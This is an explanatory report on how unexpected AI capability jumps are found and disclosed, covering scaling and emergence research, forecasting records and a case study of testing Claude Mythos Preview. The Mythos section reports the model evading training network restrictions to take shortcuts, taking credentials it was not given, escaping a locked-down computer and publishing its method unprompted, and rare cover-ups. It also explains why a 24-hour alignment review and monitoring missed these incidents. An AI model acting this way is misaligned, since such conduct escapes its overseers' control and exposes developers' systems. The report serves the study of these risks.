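# How quickly unexpected AI capability jumps come to light

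## Capability jumps and the dates that measure their discovery

A capability jump is an ability or gain in ability in an AI model that clearly exceeds what people expected from earlier models or forecasts. An early case is GPT-3, a language model (a program that continues the text it receives) that OpenAI described in May 2020. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic, recounted the case at a conference in February 2023, as reported in The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. He said that while training GPT-3, OpenAI found abilities it had not anticipated, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. The company learned that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript only after the release, from a user's tweet.

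Websites are harmless, but Amodei went on to a case that worried him, in which a developer makes a model very good at cyberattacks and doesn't know it. He thought some abilities turn up only when you "deploy it to a million people". How long do such abilities stay unnoticed, who notices them first, and how long does the news take to reach a government or the public? Measuring these delays in days or weeks requires first deciding which dates to count between, and some of those dates are hard to establish.

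### How developers make a model, and why they must find out what it can do

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make the next prediction slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which it can go back and test later.

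Next comes post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. The developer alternates between training and testing until the results are satisfactory. Engineers then build scaffolding around the model, which is software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a way to divide up work. The model can only produce text on its own, but scaffolding lets it run the code it has written, read the error message and try again.

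The company then puts the model to use. Internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems, can happen before a public release or without one. At release, customers get access through a website or a programming interface, or the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer usually also publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and risks. Outsiders see little of what happens before release. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and that policymakers know especially little about those systems.

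Engineers choose a model's training data and learning procedure, but they don't specify what it will be able to do. Its abilities result from those choices in ways nobody can read off the weights. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". For example, GPT-3's training text came mostly from the web, where people post code along with everything else, so learning to continue that text also made the model better at continuing code. OpenAI never had to decide that GPT-3 should build web pages. Researchers dispute how suddenly abilities appear as models grow, but even an ability that improves gradually stays unknown until somebody tries it.

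The developer has to search for capabilities without a complete list to check the findings against, so it can't tell when the search is done. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are.

### What people call a jump

The word covers three different events, and the clock runs differently for each.

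A new model may have an ability that its predecessors lacked, such as GPT-3's ability to make websites. The ability develops during training on the developer's machines, and for some time only the developer's staff can notice it.

An old model may turn out to do more than people thought because someone has found a better way to use it, even though its weights have not changed. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it can do with better elicitation. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. CSET notes that this can make models much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. Matuschak (2023) points out in *Emergent capabilities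 of large foundation models often surprise their creators* that people discovered the technique long after OpenAI had developed GPT-3. Anyone with access to a model could be the first to notice a jump of this kind.

Progress may also speed up without any single model standing out. To detect this, researchers need a measure that works across many models. A common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, calculates it. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The result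 measures how hard a task the model can manage, though readers often mistake it for how long the model can work unattended.

Bengio and colleagues gave a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks that AI agents can accomplish. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the pace switched from the slower rate to the faster one overnight, task length would grow by about 21% in the first month instead of 10%, a difference too small to distinguish from testing noise. After six months it would have grown 3.2-fold instead of 1.8-fold, which is hard to miss. A speed-up therefore takes months to show even with continuous measurement. It may also be uneven across tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival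 of "reasoning" models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

### Five dates and the delays between them

The history of a capability jump has five dates in it. Suppose a developer trains a model that can reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program, an ability nobody predicted. Later tests on saved checkpoints show that the March 1 checkpoint could not do this and the March 15 checkpoint could. Staff begin using the model in April, and on April 20 an engineer working on something else notices the ability. The rest of the history is in the table.

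| Date | What has happened by then | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The ability exists | The model can do the task, whether or not anyone has tried | Between March 1 and March 15 |
| First noticed | A person recognises that the model can do it | April 20 |
| Confirmed | Someone has repeated the result and ruled out a fluke, a leaked answer or human help | May 4 |
| Known to a government | An official body has received the information | May 18 |
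| Public | Anyone can read about it in something published | June 15 |

The discovery delay runs from the date the ability exists to the date someone first notices it. In the example, it is between 36 days (from March 15) and 50 days (from March 1). The disclosure delay runs from first notice to the date somebody else learns of the ability, and should be measured separately for the government and the public. It is 28 days for the government, from April 20 to May 18, and 56 days for the public. Adding the discovery delay to the public disclosure delay shows that the ability existed for between 92 and 106 days before the public learned of it.

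Confirmation splits the disclosure delay into two parts with different causes, although neither definition uses it. The developer spent 14 of the 56 days checking whether the engineer was right, and the other 42 deciding whom to tell, writing up the finding and waiting for the release. Faster tests would shorten only the first part.

Suppose the developer releases the model on June 15, with the ability described in the system card. A reader who counts from the release date would conclude that the world learned of the ability the day it appeared, when the true delay was three months or more. Outsiders often measure the speed of discovery from release dates because those are the dates they have.

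The five dates need not fall in the order of the table. When a user posts a discovery online, first notice and publication coincide, so the public disclosure delay is zero, and confirmation comes later as other people try the same thing. A government can learn of an ability before the public does or at the same time, from the same tweet. The date of first notice is only the earliest that anyone recorded. A user who finds that a model is good at something profitable or illegal has good reason to keep quiet, and if they do, the recorded date is too late by an unknown amount.

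### Why the first date is usually a range

GPT-3 is an example with real dates. Amodei did not name the tweet he had in mind, but a good candidate is one by the web developer Sharif Shameem, who had built a generator that produced the code for a page layout from a plain description. The tweet, reproduced on the web page *OpenAI's GPT-3*, is dated July 13, 2020. An MIT Technology Review article from that month, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, described his work and quoted the programmer John Carmack, who called the discovery that GPT-3 could write code "almost accidental". OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3 on May 28, so the model existed by then at the latest. If the tweet was the first notice, the discovery delay was at least 46 days. It was probably longer, since the ability must have formed at some point during training, and nobody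 outside OpenAI can say when. According to the article, OpenAI had only just begun to let selected outsiders use the model, so much of the interval passed before ordinary users could try it.

A developer is better placed than that, but still sees training only through its checkpoints. If it saves or tests one every two weeks, it can date the start of an ability only to within two weeks. A bigger problem is that a failed test is weak evidence. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have prompted it badly, withheld a tool or stopped it too soon. Any serious test includes some elicitation. METR, for instance, first tries a model on a small practice set, chooses the scaffolding that suits it and fixes spurious failures, and only then runs the full set of tasks. Still, no tester can try every prompt. In the invented example, better elicitation might have revealed the same ability in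 the March 1 copy, in which case the delay of 36 to 50 days would be too short. A successful test firmly establishes the latest date an ability could have begun, but the earliest possible date rests on a failed test and can always move back.

A date for the start of an ability also means little without the standard used to judge it. Amodei named Python as one of the surprises OpenAI had found during training. Yet in OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021), which tested whether models could write working Python programs from short descriptions, GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems. A version that OpenAI had trained further on public code solved 28.8%. GPT-3 could therefore write Python in 2020 if producing plausible code was enough, but still could not in 2021 if the programs had to run correctly, and neither standard is wrong. Time horizons also depend on the standard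 chosen. For the strongest systems that Bengio and colleagues covered, the horizon was just over two hours at a 50% success rate and about 25 minutes at 80%.

There is also no very clean way to date an ability that an old model shows only with new scaffolding. The ability could date from the end of training or from when the scaffolding was written. A workable rule is to ask what a competent user could have done with the model when training finished. Chain-of-thought prompting needed only a sentence that anyone could have typed, so it makes sense to count from the day the model was ready. If the result depends on tools that did not yet exist, or on months of further training, the ability belongs to the combination, and the count should start when all the pieces were available. Many cases will fall between these two.

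### Unexpected by whom

Whether a capability jump is surprising depends on what the observer already knew. Staff who have watched a model improve for weeks may find the jump routine, while ministry officials who first read about it on release day may be shocked.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Writers outside the company disagreed in November 2026 about how surprising this was. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress professionally, called this much acceleration from AI "very unexpected". Davidson (2026), in *Updates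 from METR report*, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the speed-up had been obvious and was consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying.

These reactions also affect how the discovery is dated. If Anthropic's staff had already noticed the faster pace, the outsiders' surprise marks the end of a disclosure delay, not the moment of discovery. Any date of first notice should therefore be listed with who noticed. Recording expectations beforehand also helps, because it lets anyone see how large the surprise was. The most bullish of the forecasters around Lifland had previously given a 50% chance that, before 2029, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. After METR's assessment, the whole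 group thought 2027 likely. For most abilities, nobody recorded an expectation beforehand, so people can disagree for years about whether there was a jump at all.

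## What forecasts and training runs reveal in advance

A developer can first notice an ability during training, often months before outsiders can use the model. Throughout a run, the developer can track the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln p. Measured in units called nats, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 1.39 for a probability of one quarter. The training loss is the average over many tokens.

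Across models of different sizes, that average falls roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. During the run, the developer can also give the checkpoints any test.

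### Why the loss does not date a skill

The loss is an average over every token in the training text, so any one skill accounts for very little of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and the model goes from guessing among the ten digits (a loss of 2.3 nats) to near certainty (0.1 nats). The overall loss falls by 0.00022 nats, which is too small to notice on a curve that is already falling.

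Measuring the loss on the task itself gives only limited warning of a jump in scores. Wei and colleagues measured it for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. Among the smaller models, the loss on the correct answers fell with size while the scores stayed close to guessing. The models were improving in some way, but the measurements did not show at what size the scores would rise sharply.

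Loss is still a good measure for comparing models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of three sizes from OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. Checkpoints with the same loss had similar scores whatever their size, both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. A developer who knew the loss at which a skill appears could therefore predict fairly well when it would appear, but developers usually learn that loss only after some model has passed it.

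### The dispute over sudden jumps

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training, when scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters and about five times as much computation. The scale at which an ability appears evidently depends on the model family as well as the task.

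A failed test can mislead even a model's makers, as happened with Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested in 2020 that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. Two years later Google's PaLM, a model of broadly the same kind with 540 billion parameters, scored well above chance. Much of GPT-3's failure was therefore due to its smaller scale.

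Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Their argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all L digits are right. If errors in different digits are independent, the chance of credit is p multiplied by itself L times, or pᴸ. For a ten-digit answer:

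| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |

The middle column falls by one at each step, while the last column hardly changes at first and then more than triples in the final step. A small test exaggerates this effect. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about an 82% chance of scoring zero. Testing only a few models also exaggerates the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues could query only four sizes in the GPT-3 family, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

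"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that many apparent jumps in ability result from how answers are scored, and tests this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers turned the jump into a steady improvement. Keeping the all-or-nothing score but generating many more test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. Of the BIG-Bench results that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent, over 92% came from two scoring rules, one requiring the output to match the target exactly and the other giving a multiple-choice answer full marks or none. The paper's calculation of how all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump assumes that errors in a sum are independent. The paper acknowledges that this is untrue (a missed carry spoils the next digit as well), but the simplified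 curves still look much like the published ones.

Users can still see an ability emerge suddenly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that fails at its last step may be useless to the person who wanted it. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy, where the quantity of interest is often inherently all-or-nothing. If a model goes from solving one problem in a thousand to solving one in three, people will experience that as a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues show that partial credit and larger tests can reveal an ability while it is still too unreliable to use, though someone must first have written a test for it.

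Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluated checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar benchmark, using two continuous metrics. These were the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. Both stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, then improved. Snell and colleagues saw the same on MMLU and on a test of common sense. These results contrast with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who had found that switching to the Brier score removed the jumps of LaMDA models on several BIG-Bench tasks. The explanation probably differs by task. All-or-nothing scoring accounts well for jumps on tasks that require long strings of digits, but less well for jumps on multiple-choice exams.

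Whether a model gains a skill can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting weights. On sums longer than those in training, the results fell into two clusters, with some models much better than others and few in between. The clusters remained when a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of the answer, replaced exact matching. The average over many such runs can rise gradually even though each model either gains the skill or doesn't. A developer usually can't afford to repeat its largest run, so it sees only one of the possible outcomes.

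Researchers still dispute whether abilities emerge suddenly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) notes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concluded that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported discontinuities even in very small models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proposed a stricter standard, under which a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, data slices and prompts, and if researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it. The dispute makes little practical difference to anyone trying to date a discovery, because on either view a low score on a checkpoint may come from a model that is far from having an ability or from one that is very close.

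### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not yet show

A checkpoint can also fail a test of something it can already do. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found this in small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained the models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, a combination missing from the training pictures. A separate program checked whether the colour and size were right.

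After about 8,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), the models in some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time they were given an ordinary prompt. The models in the other runs never did. Park and colleagues then went back through the saved checkpoints and either strengthened the network's internal signals for particular concepts, such as "blue", or exaggerated the colour values in the prompt. Each method worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, but not earlier.

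The ability was therefore present for about 2,000 steps before the usual test showed it, and in the unsuccessful runs the test never showed it. To find out what the model was learning in between, the researchers took the part of the finished network that processes the prompt and transplanted it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then worked from about the same point in training as the special methods. The model could already combine size and colour, and in the later steps it learned to connect the prompt to that ability. Neither the loss curve nor the accuracy curve showed when the ability formed.

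The gap was much larger on photographs of celebrities' faces. The researchers asked a model for images of women wearing hats, another combination absent from training. From about step 500,000, they could make the model produce these images by adjusting its internals, but it still did not produce them on request by step 2 million, when the computing budget ran out.

Park and colleagues studied small models with simple concepts, and they hypothesize that their findings extend to generative models in general. The late discovery of chain-of-thought prompting is consistent with that hypothesis. Park and colleagues also knew they were looking for small blue circles, so they knew which internal signals to strengthen. A developer lacks that knowledge when an ability is unexpected.

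### Predicting a skill from weaker models

Snell and colleagues developed a forecasting method based on fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a particular task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to do better than chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in training, than the same model with only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the starting point earlier still.

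They first fine-tuned checkpoints of the smallest OpenLLaMA model, with 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of data. For each amount, they described the scores with a line that stays flat until the loss falls to some value E and then rises:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing and A is the steepness of the rise. The starting point E shifts with the amount of fine-tuning data D, and they found that this formula described the shift well:

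E(D) = k × (log D)ᵅ + C

They fitted k, α and C to the results, then reduced D, the number of examples, to the few that fit in a prompt. The resulting E is the predicted loss at which an untuned model will begin to show the skill. They checked this prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they had left out of the fitting.

On all four tests, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the true value, which was the researchers' criterion for success. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could forecast the skill using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed for it to appear (it appeared at 4.3 and 3.9 times the computation those models had used). On the other two tests, the skill appeared at only 1.9 and 2.3 times the computation used. Forecasts from weaker models failed, and on GSM8K one forecast missed narrowly between two that succeeded.

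These factors can be converted roughly into time, because the computation used to train a model of fixed size grows in proportion to the text it has read. If the method worked as well within a single run, and a skill was due at the very end of twelve weeks of training, a factor of 3.9 would give the developer its forecast after about three weeks and a factor of 1.9 after about six. Either would leave enough time to prepare a test. Snell and colleagues contrast these factors with OpenAI's forecasts for skills that models already show to some degree, which spanned a thousandfold increase in computation.

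The margin of 0.1 nats also becomes more of a concern as models grow, because it corresponds to a larger increase in size. The researchers tried the method on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the skill would appear 0.15 nats further on, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. That is more than four times the size of the largest Llama 2 model. Checking the forecast would require training such a model on the same data.

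Another approach avoids the expense of training new models by using existing ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gathered standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. A single score, close to an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such scores together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the main score rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same computation, but after adjusting for that, Ruan and colleagues could put all the models on one scale and fit an S-shaped curve for a harder task.

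With so many models, some jumps that had looked sudden turned out to be gradual, and the paper reports that models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were enough to predict several abilities that others had called emergent. Models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent on tasks with many steps. GPT-4 already existed, so this was a test on withheld data rather than a forecast, although the researchers also registered their curves in advance to check them against later models. An S-curve is hard to fit when every model in the sample still scores no better than chance, which is the problem Snell and colleagues set out to solve. Both methods can forecast only skills that someone has chosen and built a test for.

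### How expert forecasts have turned out

People also forecast AI progress by judgement, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting many kinds of events. According to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran from June to October, just before the release of ChatGPT.

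Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For the MMLU result, the figures were 7.2% and 25%. Across those two benchmarks and two others, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. Four questions are a small sample, and they are related, since a general improvement in language models would raise all four results. Still, the errors were all in the same direction.

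A later group of forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
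| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Most respondents found the survey through a newsletter and social-media posts about AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were probably more willing than most people to predict fast progress. Their largest miss was in hacking. Based on respondents' written explanations, Epoch AI attributes the miss partly to people who did not extend the existing trend, and partly to people who thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of attack skills, and who were therefore forecasting disclosure rather than capability. Respondents as a group also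 gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expertise.

Forecasts made in 2026 also became outdated quickly. Between April 20 and May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel to forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the experts had expected over about eight months had occurred within 18 days.

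On the 38 questions from 2022 that had come due, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about slow-moving quantities. Trends are a poorer guide where progress comes in bursts, and one study from outside AI suggests how common bursts can be. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million product records to follow the best available electronic components year by year. In a detailed sample of 29 measures, such as the clock speed of memory chips, it found 63 episodes of substantial advance, of which 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. Adding 20 market indicators to the record of past advances made forecasts of the next advance worse. Electronic parts are only an analogy for language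 models, and annual data can't show whether an advance took a week or eleven months.

A comparable study of AI would need long, consistent records, and few exist. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the evidence for such forecasts. Few records gave both a system's capabilities and the resources that went into it. Benchmarks sometimes changed scale between versions, testers changed their procedures, and many of the data points came from the same few sources. A sudden change in a trend may therefore come from a change in the test as easily as from a change in the models.

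## How developers test a new model, and what happened with Claude Mythos Preview

Forecasts cover only the abilities that somebody thought to ask about, so developers still have to test the model. Testing begins during training and continues until release, and an unexpected ability can come to light at any point. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) describes the whole testing process in about 245 pages. Mythos Preview turned out to be far better at hacking than its predecessors, and Anthropic and the press have published enough dates to follow that discovery closely.

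### The stages of testing

Anthropic tests several of a model's checkpoints, which it calls snapshots. It also makes a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that make the finished model refuse dangerous requests. If a tester asks the ordinary version for help with a dangerous virus, it may refuse, and the tester can't tell from a refusal whether it could have helped.

Post-training also produces evidence about a model, because the model attempts huge numbers of tasks. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of these attempts and used its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to summarise them and rate how surprising they were. Researchers read the results at many points during training. Their most notable finding was that Mythos Preview occasionally got around the network restrictions on its training environment, without being asked to, and downloaded data that let it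 take a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of task attempts and succeeded in about 0.01%.

Automated benchmarks are the quick part of testing. In a test of designing RNA sequences, for example, each model had two hours to run its tools, and a developer can run many attempts at once. Developers also do some elicitation at this stage. For the biology tests, Anthropic gave the model research tools and rewrote prompts after studying its failures, then reported the highest score that any snapshot or helpful-only version had reached.

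Benchmarks stop being useful once they are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the test to separate stronger from weaker ones. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 problems from Cybench, the set of hacking-competition challenges, and the model solved every problem every time. The company learned that the model was good at such problems, but not how much harder a problem it could have solved. Its automated tests of AI research had the same limitation, because all its recent models had passed the thresholds on all but one.

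Tests that rely on experts take longer. More than a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, examined whether the model could help someone cause a biological catastrophe, and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it would save an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours within three days to write a laboratory protocol for producing a virus that scientists had already described in print. The 12 who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6.

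Because this work is slow, Anthropic did it on an earlier snapshot and relied on automated test scores to show that the snapshot was about as capable as the final model. If the model had gained a new ability after that snapshot, in an area the automated tests didn't cover, the experts would have missed it.

Once a snapshot is ready, the company's staff start using it in their work. They give it problems that no test designer thought of, though their reports are less reliable than a test. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, people at Anthropic claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

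In the last stage, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks, makes the final judgement. Opinion now counts for more because models score near the maximum on so many tests. To help judge whether the model could replace its researchers, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees. One thought it could already do an entry-level researcher's or engineer's job, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. The company suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

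An alarming result can prolong this stage. In February 2025, a trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic was about to release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. According to the news site Hvylya, citing a TIME investigation, five members of the company's red team (the staff who attack a model to find its dangers) spent hours going through the results and still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

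### A 24-hour review before staff could use the model

Anthropic had let staff use snapshots of earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview had very strong general capabilities, and the company worried about what such a model might do inside its own systems. For the first time, Anthropic kept the model out of tools that would let it act on its own and spent 24 hours on an alignment review, which checks whether a model will act against its developer's wishes.

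A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents, checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and pressed it to help steal its own weights, which it refused to do. They found no evidence that it was pursuing goals of its own, and research leaders then opened it to wider use.

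The review missed the most serious problems. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. Several times, an early version searched the memory of running programs and obtained passwords or other credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. In one test, an early version was instructed to escape from a locked-down computer and send the researcher a message. It gained broad internet access and sent the message, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

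Anthropic later worked out why the review had missed such things. Its automated tester could not convincingly simulate the very long working sessions where they tended to happen, and a small group could not supply the variety of tasks that the whole staff would. The 24-hour limit also pushed reviewers towards the most blatant failures. The behaviour was also rare, which made it harder to catch. Anthropic's monitoring later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. If a model does something in one attempt out of 10,000, the chance of missing it in n attempts is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% only after about 30,000 attempts. A company's staff can generate that much use in the course of ordinary work, but a dozen hurried assessments would struggle to do so.

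### What security staff saw within hours

Anthropic made the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview available for internal use on February 24, 2026. "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different," Logan Graham, who leads the company's 15-employee Frontier Red Team, told Bloomberg, according to Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*. The biggest difference was that Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities without help. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities but rarely managed to exploit them.

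Nicholas Carlini, who researches for Anthropic how hackers could use its models, first tried Claude Mythos Preview while he was at a wedding in Bali. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, which carries the opening of Bloomberg's account, dates this to an evening in February, when Anthropic had "just" opened the model for internal review. Carlini was staggered by what it could do. If he got access on February 24, he saw this ability by February 28, at most four days later. Tangermann adds that Carlini quickly got the model past security protections and into sensitive data.

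These hours and days count only from when the security staff got access. The ability must have formed earlier, during training, so the delay in discovering it was longer by an unknown amount. Some of the skill was already visible in the training records, where Mythos Preview reached the internet with the same trick it later used to escape from the locked-down computer.

Once specialists had access, they could easily bring out the ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold in which researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program", and let it work. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had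 a complete, working exploit by the next morning.

People whose job is to make that request of every new model will almost certainly find an ability that needs so little prompting. So the speed of this discovery is a poor guide to how quickly Anthropic would notice an ability in a field where it has no specialists, or one that appears only with an unusual prompt.

### Forty-two days to the announcement

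Over the following weeks, a small team used the model to look for zero-days, which are previously unknown vulnerabilities. This also helped confirm the ability, since a model can't have memorised a flaw that no one has described. The model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The thousand runs that led to this discovery cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues also paid security professionals to check the model's reports. In 89% of 198 cases, the professionals gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

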